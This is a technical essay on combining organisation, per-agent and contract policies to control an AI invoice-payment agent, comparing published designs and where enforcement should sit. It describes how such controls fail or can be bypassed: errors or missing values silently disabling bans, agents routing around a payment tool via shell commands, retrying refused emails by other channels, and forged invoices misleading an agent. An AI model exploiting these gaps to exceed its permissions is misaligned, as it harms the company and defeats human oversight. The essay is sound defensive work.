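The opposite gap remains when the organisation policy has no rule about a permission. If the developer adds a permission to book meeting rooms, for example, deny-overrides allows the booking on the developer's authority alone. The organisation policy therefore needs a default denial as well. The per-agent policy should instead end in a default permission, because it exists only to lower a payment limit. With these defaults, no layer can return "not applicable", so deny-overrides and intersection agree on every request that doesn't cause an error.

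The default must apply only when no other rule in its layer does. If somebody writes it as an ordinary "deny everything" rule and pools it with the others, deny-overrides will refuse every request the agent makes, including the €1,800 payment.

### When an added rule widens permissions

A company that keeps adding rules wants to know that a new one can't quietly undo an earlier restriction. One example starts with only the organisation policy, in a system that denies requests by default, and adds a single permission from the contract.

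- Under permit-overrides, adding the email clause lifts the ban on external email.
- Under first-applicable, the clause lifts the ban if it goes above it in the list. Below it, the clause does nothing for suppliers.
- Under most-specific, the clause lifts the ban wherever it goes.
- Under deny-overrides, the clause can't lift the ban. But the meeting-room clause still grants something new, because no rule covered meeting rooms before.

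Deny-overrides protects against actions that someone has explicitly forbidden, but not against those that no one thought to mention. Intersection protects against both when the company adds a whole layer, as the proof about added policies showed.

Under permit-overrides with a default of denial, prohibitions have no effect on any decision. A request that some rule permits will pass despite any prohibition, and the default refuses all other requests anyway. Masoumzadeh and colleagues' formula for this combination therefore contains only the permissions.

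### Errors and missing facts

An enforcement point that blocks only on "deny" lets payments through when the supplier register is down. A combining algorithm can cause the same failure one step earlier if it skips the contract's error the way deny-overrides skips "not applicable". The result then depends only on the other two layers, and the enforcement point receives an ordinary "permit". Anyone who can overload the register can switch off the contract's check on payees this way, so an error in any layer has to count as a failure to permit.

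Some software hides the problem by treating a comparison with a missing value as false. Consider two rules about a payee whose record has no country:

```
deny pay    if payee.country is on the sanctions list
permit pay  if payee.country is on the approved list
```

The gap in the data makes both conditions false, so neither rule applies. This makes the policy more permissive where the rule is a prohibition and more restrictive where it is a permission.

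A safer approach is to permit a request only if it would pass regardless of the missing value. During an outage of the supplier register, the agent can still read purchase orders, because reading them doesn't depend on the register. Within one layer, a permission that fails to evaluate is harmless if another rule already permits the request, but a prohibition that fails to evaluate isn't safe to ignore, because it might have applied.

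Sending errors to a clerk for approval helps only if the clerk has some other way to find out whether the supplier is registered. Otherwise the clerk has to guess, with less time to think about it than the person who wrote the rule had.

### One pool of statements: the Unified Policy Architecture

Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, complains that enforcement approaches for AI applications handle one policy at a time, although companies need several overlapping ones. Some recent designs combine several policies, but they differ on the cases above.

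Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, put all of a company's statements into one pool. Each statement has one of three effects: allow, deny or approve. The last suspends the action until a person has agreed to it. The system collects every statement that matches a request, then resolves conflicts by four criteria in this order:

1. Priority, with the higher number winning.
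2. Effect, with deny ahead of approve and approve ahead of allow.
3. Specificity, with narrower statements ahead of broader ones.
4. Version.

This rule considers priority before effect, so it is not deny-overrides. If the contract's email statement has priority 20 and the organisation's ban has priority 10, the agent can email its suppliers. But when Raghav and colleagues define their policy language later in the paper, they leave out priority and state that a denial defeats a permission, which would block the email. Their statement format has no priority field either. Two programmers working from different sections of the paper could build one system that allows the email and another that blocks it. This difference affects the most important property a security team would want to rely on.

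Specificity matters less than its place in the list suggests. When the system compares specificity, all the remaining statements have the same effect, so a narrower statement can't turn a refusal into a permission. Specificity might still decide whose approval counts. If one statement requires a clerk's approval for payments and a narrower one requires the finance manager's approval for payments to new suppliers, the narrower one presumably prevails.

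The architecture denies a request by default only when no statement in the whole pool matches it. The payroll request matches the organisation's statement about finance records, so the agent can read payroll even if its contract doesn't list it. A contract that only lists permissions therefore sets no upper limit on the agent's access. To set one, the developer would have to write the contract as a prohibition that denies the invoice agent every operation except the listed ones. This is probably possible, because the language has a "not equals" operator.

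Pooling also affects what Raghav and colleagues call industry policy packs, ready-made collections of statements for fields such as healthcare or banking. Their example for banks allows a fraud-detection agent to put a temporary hold on a high-risk transaction and requires a fraud officer's approval before the agent blocks an account. If a bank had never allowed its agents to hold transactions, importing the pack would allow it. After the import, the system treats the pack's statements the same as the bank's own.

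Missing facts are a risk here too, because conditions in this language are either true or false. In one example, a statement denies a prompt if a language model scores it at 0.80 or more as a likely injection or jailbreak, while a general statement allows prompts. If the scoring model is unavailable and the software records "no threat found", the denial doesn't apply and the general statement lets the prompt through.

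### Approvals, limits and duties in AgentBound

Many verdicts are conditional. A layer might permit a payment on condition that a clerk approves it, that the amount stays under a limit, or that the host keeps a record.

Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, describe a framework called AgentBound that combines all three kinds of condition. Three separate authorities judge each proposed action. Delegated authorisation covers what the agent may access. A signed "constitution" contains the owner's rules about conduct, such as when the agent should consult somebody. A contract for the site where the agent acts describes the action's consequences, including whether anyone can reverse it. Each authority returns a verdict of permit, review or deny, along with any constraints and obligations, and AgentBound combines them as follows:

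- The strictest verdict wins.
- All constraints must hold.
- Obligations accumulate.

In Kaul and colleagues' example, an advertising agent tries to launch a campaign. Its authorisation permits this, but its constitution requires review, so the combined verdict is review and a person has to approve the launch.

The invoice agent's contract requires a clerk's approval when a supplier's bank details have changed in the last 30 days. A payment of €1,800 to such a supplier gets "permit" from the organisation policy and "review" from the contract, so it goes to the clerk. The organisation policy denies a payment of €12,000, and the clerk's approval can't override that denial. Kaul and colleagues state that an approval satisfies a review requirement but doesn't extend the agent's authorisation.

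If two layers name different approvers, accumulation means that both have to agree. The facts can change while a request awaits approval. A payment that fits into the daily budget at 10 a.m. may exceed it by the time the clerk approves it at 4 p.m. The decision point should therefore evaluate the request again before releasing it.

Numeric limits are easier. AgentBound's principle of keeping both tests avoids MAPL's problem with minimums, because the software never has to work out which number is stricter. Together, the two tests can still rule out every amount. If the organisation limits some type of payment to €300 and a department requires each one to be at least €500 to save bank fees, the agent can't make any payment of that type. A program could find such conflicts when somebody loads the rules, before an agent runs into them.

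Duties are harder because some can't be ranked by strictness. Suppose the organisation policy obliges the host to keep a full copy of every payment request, including suppliers' bank details, for seven years, and the contract obliges it to delete those details after 30 days. Neither duty is stricter than the other. Accumulation imposes both on the host, which can't fulfil both.

AgentBound releases an action only if the host has satisfied all its obligations. Applied literally, this rule would stop the agent from paying anybody. But the contradiction in this example becomes visible only after 30 days, long after the money has been sent. The Unified Policy Architecture has a similar weakness. It reports the outcome "failed" when the host can't complete a mandatory duty, but it also allows duties that come after the action. If such a duty fails, the architecture reports this correctly, but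 the payment has already gone through.

Even when duties are compatible, the result can depend on the order in which they run. In the Unified Policy Architecture, each plug-in works on the output of the one before, so the log will contain bank details unless the plug-in that removes them runs before the one that writes the log. A company could reasonably want either result, so it should choose the order deliberately. If two duties contradict each other, someone with authority over whoever wrote each one has to decide in advance which takes precedence.

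Kaul and colleagues have published a benchmark design but no results, so there is no evidence yet about how often AgentBound would decide correctly in practice. AgentBound also leaves whoever writes the rules to choose what an authority returns when none of its rules covers a request. An authority with no rule about payroll still has to return one of the three verdicts, and the payroll request succeeds or fails depending on which one it returns.

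### Required and granted policies in Tether

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for coding agents that combines whole policies instead of pooling their rules. The monitor runs each command in a disposable layer on top of the file system, uses the command's system calls to identify the files and network addresses it accessed, and keeps the results only if the policy permits them.

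Within a single policy, Tether uses deny-overrides, with a default for actions that no rule covers. A policy can also require or grant another policy. If it requires another, an action must pass both. If it grants another, the granted policy counts only when none of the first policy's own rules covers the action. The action then passes if either the first policy's default or the granted policy allows it.

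Suppose the invoice agent's contract grants a shared policy that lets finance agents look up exchange rates. The contract has no rule of its own about exchange rates, so the lookup passes. If the contract had a rule against the lookup, the grant wouldn't override it. A grant can't override a required policy either, so developers can reuse common permissions through grants without weakening the organisation's bans.

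The position of the "require" lines matters. If the developer's contract is the top-level policy and is supposed to require the organisation policy, the developer can escape the organisation policy by leaving out one line. It is safer for the security team to write a short outer policy that requires all three layers. In a simplified form of Tether's notation, it would look like this:

```
security_policy invoiceAgent where
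  require organisationPolicy    -- ends in: default deny
  require agentPolicy           -- ends in: default allow
  require invoiceContract       -- ends in: default deny
  default allow
```

The outer policy has no rules and allows everything by default, so the agent can do exactly what all three required policies allow. It can't email suppliers, read payroll or book meeting rooms. Tether's existing rules cover files, networks and privileges, so a company would have to add an action for payments.

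Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy engine in Lean and proved several properties of it. If one of a policy's own rules denies an action, adding more rules to that policy never changes the denial. No rule, default or grant can bypass a required policy. Reordering rules or policies doesn't change the decision, whereas under first-applicable it can do so by accident. An action that Tether refuses leaves the recorded state unchanged.

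That state consists mostly of secrecy labels. In Sistla and colleagues' running example, an agent uploads a harmless report to an outside site, overwrites the report with a confidential server inventory, and tries to upload it again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows the first and refuses the second because the overwritten report now has the inventory's label.

As with usage counters, adding a rule can do more than narrow permissions when decisions depend on state. Suppose somebody adds a rule against copying the inventory. Tether now refuses the copy, so the report keeps its public label and the second upload passes. Without the added rule, Tether would have refused that upload, but allowing it is harmless because the report no longer contains anything confidential.

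Labels also bring back the problem of missing information. In the example, every file except the inventory starts out labelled public, so a confidential file that nobody has relabelled can leave the company. Administrators can choose a more cautious default label, but that would presumably cause more false denials.

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether with one policy, built from four required policies, on recorded agent runs from two collections of coding tasks. The runs included 344 attack runs and 1,590 benign ones. Tether blocked every in-scope attack, with false-positive rates of 2.3% on one collection and 5.0% on the other. The scope excludes attacks that work through things Tether doesn't trace, such as database queries and background services, although Tether can detect and block those interactions as a whole. It also excludes attacks that break no rule about data flow or access.

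The policy in this test ended in "default allow", so it restricted only what its rules named. A capability contract has to deny anything it does not explicitly allow. The false-positive rates are therefore weak evidence of how often such a contract would block legitimate actions, and I expect it would do so more often.

The three designs treat the invoice agent's difficult cases differently.

| | Unified Policy Architecture | Tether | AgentBound |
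|---|---|---|---|
| What it combines | Single statements in one pool | Whole policies, required or granted | Judgments from three authorities |
| Email to a supplier | Refused, unless the contract's statement has a higher priority | Refused | Refused |
| Reading payroll, which the contract doesn't mention | Allowed | Refused, if the contract ends in a default denial | Depends on the verdict an authority returns when it has no rule |
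| Approval by a person | Ranks between deny and allow | Not among its verdicts | Ranks between deny and permit |

### Translating rules from one scheme to another

A developer might write a contract as an ordered list for a decision point that uses first-applicable, then find that the company's central system uses deny-overrides. Masoumzadeh and colleagues work out when a translation exists that permits exactly the same requests.

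In most of the schemes studied, including every one with denials, a rule can require conditions to be true but can't require them to be false. This affects the contract's approval clause, which involves three conditions: the payee is registered (`R`), the bank details changed recently (`B`) and the clerk has approved (`A`).

| Conditions that hold | Decision |
|---|---|
| `R` | Pay |
| `R` and `B` | Refuse |
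| `R`, `B` and `A` | Pay |

An ordered list can express this easily:

1. Permit if `R`, `B` and `A`.
2. Deny if `B`.
3. Permit if `R`.

Deny-overrides with a default denial can't permit the first and third cases while refusing the second. The rule that permits the first case also applies in the second, because `R` still holds there, so only a denial rule can refuse the second. But every condition that holds in the second case also holds in the third, so the denial rule applies there too and overrides any permission.

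In general, this scheme can express only policies without such a gap. If a policy permits a request in one situation and in another where further conditions hold, it must also permit the request when only some of those further conditions hold. Masoumzadeh and colleagues call such policies convex and prove that the scheme can express all of them. They also establish exactly which policies the other schemes can express.

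| Scheme | What it can express |
|---|---|
| First-applicable, default denial | Any policy |
| Permissions only, but rules can test that a condition is false | Any policy |
| Deny-overrides, default denial | Policies with no refusal between two permissions |
| Permit-overrides, default permission | Policies with no permission between two refusals |
| Permit-overrides, default denial | Policies in which further conditions never turn a permission into a refusal |
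| Deny-overrides, default permission | Policies in which further conditions never turn a refusal into a permission |

The second row suggests a solution for the developer, whose problem came from the choice of conditions as much as the choice of algorithm. If the finance system supplies a new attribute, "bank details unchanged", two permissions are enough. One allows payment if the payee is registered and the details are unchanged, and the other allows it if the payee is registered and the clerk has approved.

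Denials therefore add no expressive power once rules can test whether a condition is false. They are still useful when different teams write the rules, because a security team can add a denial without editing anyone else's permissions.

It is sometimes quick to check whether a rule set can move to a weaker scheme. If a set denies by default and contains even one explicit denial, it can't move from deny-overrides to permit-overrides with the same default, unless it permits nothing. The organisation's ban on external email would be enough to prevent the move.

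Checking whether an ordered list can be translated into deny-overrides is hard in general. Three situations like the ones in the approval example are enough to prove that it can't, but proving that no such situations exist is co-NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that stays fast in the worst case. A simple search has to go through every combination of true and false conditions, and 30 conditions have more than a billion. The invoice agent's contract has too few conditions for this to matter, but a large company's firewall-style list might have enough. The results don't cover most-specific, or rule sets that can return errors.

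The company can avoid translation by letting each layer keep its own algorithm and allowing an action only if every layer allows it. The developer's ordered list then stays as it is, and no ordering of its rules can lift the ban on external email.

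## What if the combined rules block work the agent is meant to do?

The ban on external email protects the company but stops the accounts payable agent from asking suppliers for missing information. Whenever a supplier sends an invoice without a purchase-order number, the agent drafts a question and the decision point refuses the email. The contract and the organisation policy both existed before the first invoice arrived, so comparing them would have revealed the conflict without running the agent.

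### Before deployment or after a failed call

If nobody compares the two documents, the conflict first appears as a failed call. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes AgenticRei, a policy system that answers a forbidden call with a structured message about the violation. What happens next depends on the language model, which might report the problem to a clerk, try the same email again or look for another way to reach the supplier, such as the payment reference. Meanwhile the invoice goes unpaid. Whoever investigates will be under pressure to get it paid, and a broad new permission is often the quickest fix.

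Joshi and colleagues describe a pattern of such fixes in financial firms, which they call authority creep. Teams relax an agent's confirmation requirements and raise its thresholds a little at a time, until it has high-risk powers but still has the oversight designed for a cautious pilot.

An admission check compares the contract with the company's other rules when somebody deploys the agent. It looks for requests that the contract permits and the other layers don't:

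`C − (O ∩ A)`

For the invoice agent, only the email clause is left over. The company then has to decide what to do about it.

Rejecting the agent would be simple, but it would also stop the reading and paying that nobody objects to. The developer's easiest way past the rejection would be to delete the email clause, and then no document would record that the job needs email.

Trimming the contract to what the policy allows lets the agent start work. The effective permissions are the same as without the check, since the intersection would have blocked the emails anyway. But the company now knows about the gap, so it can hide the email tool from the model and have the agent pass missing order numbers to a clerk. If software trims the contract without telling anyone, the agent will keep drafting emails it can't send.

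The company could also send the difference to the people who wrote the two rules for review. That seems right for supplier email, because both sides had good reasons for their rules, and the agent can run on the trimmed contract while they decide. If contracts marked each clause as essential or optional, software could trim the optional ones and send only the essential ones to people.

An admission check finds contradictions but not omissions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that an agent often receives its permissions before its plan is complete, because it may discover what it needs only after seeing intermediate results. If matching invoices turns out to require delivery notes, a contract that omits them will pass the check, and the agent will fail during the task. The company also has to repeat the check whenever the policy or the contract changes.

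### A signed chain of permissions

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, propose a protocol for agents from different organisations that builds a similar comparison into each agent's credentials. Permissions pass through four stages, none of which can add to what it receives:

1. The developer declares the most that the agent could need and signs the declaration.
2. The operator, here the company that runs the agent, selects a subset.
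3. A registry verifies the developer's signature, checks that the selection really is a subset, and signs a credential that ties it to the agent's cryptographic key.
4. When the agent starts a session with another agent, the session gets only permissions within both agents' signed limits. The receiving agent's own policy can narrow them further.

The invoice agent's developer would declare reading, payments and email, and the company would select only reading and payments. If someone at the company added payroll, which the developer never declared, the registry would refuse to sign.

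But the registry would sign a selection that included supplier email, because the developer declared it. The subset check compares the operator's selection with the developer's declaration, and neither includes the company's ban. The company therefore has to check the selection against its own policy before submitting it.

InterSAGE also checks individual tools. Each tool comes with a signed list of the permissions it requires, and if any of them is outside the agent's limit, the whole tool fails verification. An email tool that requires access to external mail would fail even if the agent needed it only to write to colleagues.

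A related design by the same group, an operating system for agents, applies intersection more widely. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, define an agent's effective permissions as

`developer's set ∩ operator's set ∩ context's set`

where the last set contains what the current circumstances allow. They also intersect the permissions of skills, reusable packages of code, when a workflow combines several of them.

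Taking the literal intersection of all the skills' permissions would block ordinary work. Suppose one skill reads invoices and declares only file access, while another writes to suppliers and declares only messaging. Their intersection is empty, so a workflow that combined them could do neither task. Intersection is suitable when several rules govern the same action. Skills that do different parts of a job need the union of their permissions, kept within the agent's overall limit, and ideally each skill could use only the permissions it declared.

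The signatures make an agent's limit hard to tamper with. If an administrator later misconfigures the policy engine to allow every tool, the agent still can't exceed its credential. Zou and colleagues conclude in the InterSAGE paper that a misconfigured policy can deny legitimate access but can never grant unauthorised capabilities.

This is true only if "unauthorised" means "outside the signed limit". The operator's selection is also configuration. If a developer declares access to every finance system as a precaution, and the operator accepts the whole list, the registry will find a valid subset and sign it. The signature shows who approved the limit and that nobody has changed it since, but not that anyone considered whether an invoice agent needs payroll access.

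The guarantee also depends on an honest registry and on the security of the component that holds the agent's key. It doesn't cover an agent that misuses permissions it properly holds, for example because a forged invoice misled it. Both papers present designs rather than test results and leave formal proofs to later work.

### What a program can decide about two sets of rules

It is easy to see that a limit of €2,000 fits inside a limit of €5,000, but much harder to compare two policies with hundreds of rules, some of which cancel others. Cedar, a language for authorisation rules, lets a program make this comparison. *Cedar* (2024) explains that a compiler turns each set of rules into a logical formula, and a solver then searches for a request that one set allows and the other doesn't.

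In simplified notation, the two rules about email might be:

```
contract:      permit email if recipient.registeredSupplier
organisation:  permit email if recipient.internal
```

The solver would return a counterexample, such as an email to a registered supplier who isn't internal. A reviewer can understand the example without reading formulas. If the solver finds no counterexample, none exists, whereas passing a set of test cases rules out problems only for the requests tested.

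Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*, list the questions that this method can decide.

| Property | Question about the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Inclusion | Does the contract permit only what the organisation policy permits? |
| Equivalence | Does a tidied-up version of the contract permit exactly the same requests as the old one? |
| Emptiness | Is there any email that both layers permit? |

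Checking both inclusion and emptiness would help the company choose between trimming and review. If a contract allowed payments of up to €8,000 under a €5,000 limit, inclusion would fail, but trimming would keep most of the clause. If the contract allowed email only to suppliers, and suppliers were always external, trimming would leave nothing of the email clause.

AutoCedar uses a language model to write Cedar policies and checks them against "floors" and "ceilings". A floor is a set of requests the policy must allow, and a ceiling limits what it may allow. When layers are combined by intersection, each acts as a ceiling, so a system that refuses every request satisfies them all. A floor could list the requests the invoice agent must make to do its job. If supplier email is a floor and the company's ban is a ceiling, no policy can satisfy both. AutoCedar sends such conflicts back for review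 instead of letting deny-overrides settle them silently.

The solver can't check whether the floors and ceilings express what people want. When given the floors and ceilings for 221 benchmark tasks, AutoCedar produced a policy that satisfied them every time. In a test of how well it captured intent, its policy was equivalent to an independently prepared reference in 178 of 200 cases (89%), compared with 132 (66%) when the same model wrote the policy directly.

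Some mistakes come from the terms used in the rules. In an example from Vatsa and colleagues, band members may download their own band's new album. If the system records only that someone has the role "band member", members of every other band can download it too, and no later check can detect the error. The term "registered supplier" could cause the same problem at a company whose subsidiaries keep separate registers.

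The solver also checks every possible state of the company's data. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), it searches for a combination of a request and stored data on which the policies differ. Even if all of today's suppliers had internal addresses, the solver would report the email clause as a conflict, because the rules don't prevent an external supplier from being added to the register. This is useful because the register can change after deployment.

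Cedar skips any rule that causes an error during evaluation, so it could skip a ban that depends on a missing value. AutoCedar therefore also checks that the finished policy never raises an error.

Comparing the rules at deployment can't show whether a budget of €12,000 a day is enough, because that depends on the invoices that arrive each day. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) uses "admission" for a run-time decision on each action that takes the agent's earlier actions into account. A check at deployment can't do this because it happens before the agent has acted.

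### Granting an exception

Suppose the review concludes that the invoice agent should be able to email registered suppliers. Under pure intersection, if `O` excludes these emails, the exception has to be made in `O`. Changing the contract or the per-agent policy can't allow them, because `O ∩ A ∩ C` contains only actions that are in `O`. Adding a layer for exceptions wouldn't help either, because a new layer can only narrow permissions.

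The security team can edit the organisation policy to let the invoice agent email registered suppliers. This is consistent with the claim that no layer can widen another, because the team is changing the broadest layer, which it wrote itself. But if the team writes the exception for registered suppliers without naming the agent, every other agent whose contract already declares supplier email will be able to email them too.

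The policy can also provide for approval in advance:

```
permit email outside the company
  if the recipient is a registered supplier
  and the security team has approved this message
```

A request includes its context, so an email with an approval attached is a different request from the same email without one. Approving the email changes the request but not the organisation policy `O`, which permitted the approved email from the start. Raghav and colleagues give a similar example, in which a high-risk database operation requires explicit approval.

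Zhou and Zhang also use "approval" in a stronger sense, to mean confirmation that permits a sensitive operation or expands the permissions granted for a task. Organisational policy still limits what can be granted. Under this definition, a clerk's approval might raise the invoice agent's payment limit from €2,000 to €3,000, if the contract allows it, but it can't lift the email ban, because that would in effect let the clerk overrule the security team.

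Some products can't refer a request to a person for approval. *Context Kubernetes* (2026) notes that AWS's AgentCore Policy only allows or denies a request, and doesn't route it to an approver through a channel isolated from the agent.

Rajagopalan and Rao exclude overrides from MAPL because their proofs would no longer hold. Their example of a temporary group is an emergency policy that extends the company's base policy. It requires approval from the chief information security officer and has a two-hour window. In MAPL, "extends" means "intersects with", so the emergency policy can't permit anything that the base policy denies.

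If an administrator adds this policy to the agent's usual ones, the agent loses permissions. It gains some only if the new policy replaces old ones. For example, if an invoice agent moved into a group directly under the organisation policy, and its per-agent policy and contract no longer applied, then for two hours it could pay up to €10,000, but it still couldn't email a supplier. Anyone who can put agents into such groups can therefore give them more permissions.

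Joshi and colleagues use a priority rule. Their deontic policies state what an agent may, must and must not do. In their example, an organisation prohibits exporting regulated datasets. A second rule permits export when the agent presents a credential from a compliance authority named in the policy, and the priority rule ranks this permission above the prohibition. An agent with no credential, or one from another issuer, remains blocked. The security team could handle supplier email the same way.

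Whether a priority rule lets one layer widen another depends on who can write the rule. In the example, the prohibition, the permission and the priority rule all belong to one export policy. If the security team controls that policy, the exception is part of `O`. If a developer could add priority rules, a contract could lift any ban. Joshi and colleagues say that a higher authority can govern priority rules, but they leave open how a subordinate authority could extend its parent's rules without overriding them. An admission check would also need static analysis to find conflicts, which they acknowledge their policy language still lacks.

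The published export rule checks who issued the credential and whether the dataset is regulated, but it doesn't tie the credential to a particular dataset, a date or even the act of exporting. Read literally, the rule would accept any credential from the compliance authority for exporting any regulated dataset. An exception for the invoice agent should at least name the agent, the permitted recipients and an expiry date. The prototype also only simulates the credential check, matching the issuer without verifying a signature.

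Another of their examples shows how an exception can leave out the ordinary case. A payments agent may not make high-value payments by itself, but a credential from the treasury authority lifts this ban. The policy denies by default, and its only permission to pay requires the treasury credential, so on its own it would also block small routine payments. A floor for routine payments would have exposed the gap before deployment.

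| Exception | Does the supplier email get through? | Does a narrower layer widen a broader one? |
|---|---|---|
| The security team edits the organisation policy | Yes | No |
| The organisation policy already allows email with approval | Yes, once approved | No |
| A clerk's approval overrides the organisation policy | Yes | Yes, if the clerk's authority comes from a narrower layer |
| The agent joins a temporary MAPL group | No | No, but removing layers can widen permissions |
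| The organisation policy contains a priority rule | Yes, with the credential | No |
| The contract contains a priority rule | Yes | Yes |

In every case where the email gets through and no layer widens a broader one, the exception is in the organisation policy.

### Emergency access

Suppose the supplier register is down and the electricity company will cut off the office tonight unless somebody pays its bill. The decision point can't confirm that the electricity company is a registered supplier, so it correctly refuses the agent's payment. There is no time to edit and test a policy.

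This kind of emergency override is called break-glass access. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) reserves it for people. A certified operator signs an override request, and the system carries it out only if the signature is valid and a separate emergency policy authorises the change. Each override raises an alert and leaves a permanent record. Agents cannot access the credentials for overrides, and the system's security theorem explicitly excludes them from its scope. The guarantee about agents therefore still holds when the finance manager uses an override to pay the electricity bill.

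Companies sometimes keep a powerful account ready for emergencies, but an attacker can use such an account too. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) recommends accounts with no standing permissions, which people can use only to request temporary access. Several people must approve each request, and activating the account alerts the security team immediately. These approvals delay access, so the company needs enough approvers who can be reached at night.

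Hospitals face a similar problem when a patient can't consent to the release of health records. In *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026), verified evidence of an emergency leads to a signed token that limits which records a person can see and for how long, but the evidence itself grants no access. This separation is at least as important for an AI agent, because a forged invoice can contain a convincing story about an emergency. The invoice agent can report that the power is about to go off, but someone else has to confirm it before anybody issues a token.

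## Where must the rules be enforced?

A policy, a contract or an emergency token limits the agent only if some component checks it before the money moves. The invoice agent's €1,800 payment to a registered supplier passes through several components that could do this:

1. The language model produces a structured call with the name of the payment tool, a supplier number and the amount.
2. The agent framework, the library on which the developer built the host, reads the call and finds the matching tool.
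3. The framework sends the call to a gateway, a separate program between the agent and its tools, which forwards it to the payment tool.
4. The payment tool looks up the supplier's bank account and asks the operating system for a network connection to the bank.
5. The bank's interface receives an account number, an amount and a credential, and makes the transfer.

### What each place can check

| Place | Information available there | What a check there relies on |
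|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | The call, the conversation and earlier calls | The host's own code, and the agent having no route around it |
| Tool gateway | The agent's identity, the tool and its arguments | Every route to the tool leading through the gateway |
| Operating system | Processes, files and network addresses | A correct match between those and the company's rules |
| Receiving service | The account, the amount and the credential | The credential or the service's own settings containing the company's limits |

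Agent frameworks such as LangChain and CrewAI already let developers attach extra code. Microsoft (2026) designed its Agent Governance Toolkit to use this feature, so that developers can add checks without rewriting their agents. But the checks cover only calls that pass through the framework. An agent that can run shell commands may be able to contact the bank without using the payment tool.

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) finds that, without such additions, frameworks lack basic building blocks for authorisation. The Model Context Protocol leaves authorisation to the host. According to *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), the coding agents Cursor and Claude Code (in its default mode) ask the user to allow a whole tool connected through the protocol, either once or always. A user who chose "always" for a payment tool would have approved payments of any amount to any payee.

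Microsoft's *Securing MCP* argues for a separate layer to check policy before a call runs, because the protocol has no built-in point for doing so. *Mandato* (2026) describes a gateway that the agent connects to as if it were the tool server. The gateway then connects to the real servers, which accept connections only from its cryptographic identity, so an agent that discovers a server's address still can't use the server. *Bounded Agents* (2026) keeps the tool's own authorisation in place behind the gateway. Its gateway also blocks any action it can't record, so a logging failure would stop all payments.

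The operating system can enforce rules on routes that a framework misses. It could block every connection to the bank except the payment tool's. But that connection is normally encrypted, so the operating system can't distinguish a payment of €9,000 from one of €1,800.

*Beyond OAuth* (2026) puts the check inside the server that owns the tool, so decisions don't depend on a separate policy service. Each operator can adopt the scheme independently, but a server that doesn't use it has no such check. A check at the bank's interface is the hardest to bypass because the transfer happens there, but the bank can't check invoices against the company's purchase orders.

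The gateway is probably the best place to enforce the invoice agent's contract. The operating system can block other routes to the bank. If the bank offers a transfer limit, that would contain the damage when the gateway fails.

### Why a rule in the prompt isn't enforcement

Suppose the developer moves the €2,000 limit from the contract into the prompt. The decision point now applies only the per-agent policy's limit of €5,000. If a misleading invoice causes the model to propose a payment of €3,000, no component will stop it. Microsoft considers prompt instructions useful as a first line of defence, but not enforceable.

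When a second model reviews each call, the host can withhold the call until the model answers. *Options, Not Clicks* objects that such a model's decisions are opaque and can vary. A company might accept those drawbacks for judging the tone of an email, but it doesn't need a model to enforce a payment limit, which only requires comparing two numbers.

### Microsoft's Agent Control Specification

Microsoft announced the Agent Control Specification (ACS) on 2 June 2026. It is meant to let a security team write a rule once and apply it in different frameworks. Its central file, the manifest, names the policies, describes the tools and specifies at which of eight possible interception points the host must request a decision.

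| Point | When the host asks | Possible use for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| `agent_startup` | Before the session starts | Refuse to start without an approved contract |
| `input` | Before the model receives the user's input | Check which employee made the request |
| `pre_model_call` | Before any text goes to the model | Look for payroll data |
| `post_model_call` | Before the host acts on the response | Look for a call to a hidden tool |
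| `pre_tool_call` | Before a tool runs | Check the payee and amount |
| `post_tool_call` | Before a tool's result goes back to the model | Look for instructions hidden in an invoice |
| `output` | Before the final response leaves the agent | Look for bank details |
| `agent_shutdown` | At the end of the session | Record the total paid |

The payment limit belongs at `pre_tool_call`, since the money has already gone by `post_tool_call`. The host sends ACS a snapshot of the session, and ACS turns it into a standard policy input. For the invoice agent, with invented values, it could look like this:

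```
{
  "intervention_point": "pre_tool_call",
  "policy_target": { "value": { "supplier": 4711, "amount": 1800 } },
  "snapshot":      { "agent": "invoice-agent", "paid_today": 10400 },
  "annotations":   { "supplier_status": "registered" },
  "tool":          { "name": "pay" }
}
```

The policy target is what the rule examines, here the payment's arguments. Annotations contain evidence from classifiers or other services. The rule produces one of four verdicts: "allow", "warn", "deny" or "escalate". A warning lets the action proceed, so it cannot enforce a hard limit. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, which documents the version in its toolkit, requires the host to send an escalated action to an approver, or to refuse it if none is available.

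That version adds a fifth verdict, "transform", which alters the content. This works well for removing bank details from a message. But using it to cut a €3,000 payment to €2,000 would leave the supplier with a partial payment that nobody had requested, so a refusal is better.

In Microsoft's worked example, an email agent must not write to external recipients, which is almost exactly the company's email ban. One manifest attaches a single rule to `pre_tool_call`, and Python and Node hosts get the same "deny" for an outside address. The Agent Governance Toolkit's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* explains that ACS is the decision point and the host is the enforcement point. ACS can't block the email itself, so a host that never calls ACS or ignores its decision will send the email.

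Each interception point also has only one policy, so the company has to combine its three rule layers inside that policy or when the toolkit merges manifests. Even with ACS, the company still has to choose how to combine them. The toolkit's version is still a public preview, so its details may change.

### Rules that depend on earlier actions

In the example input, the agent has already paid €10,400 today. Another €1,800 would bring the total to €12,200, over the contract's daily budget of €12,000, so the rule should refuse the payment. But ACS keeps no record between calls. If the host leaves an earlier payment of €1,200 out of the snapshot, the new total comes to €11,000 and the payment passes, even though the rule and the calculation are both correct.

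Microsoft's own reason for looking at history is that the data an agent has read can affect whether a credential is safe to use. For example, a credential for the messaging service Slack may be safe for posting a meeting summary but become dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. A rule can make this distinction only if the host has recorded what the agent read.

A checker can keep the record itself, so the record doesn't depend on the host assembling it correctly each time. Shivakumar and colleagues' Agenra does this when it deducts quota before a tool runs. The record still omits payments that bypass the checker, such as those made from the command line.

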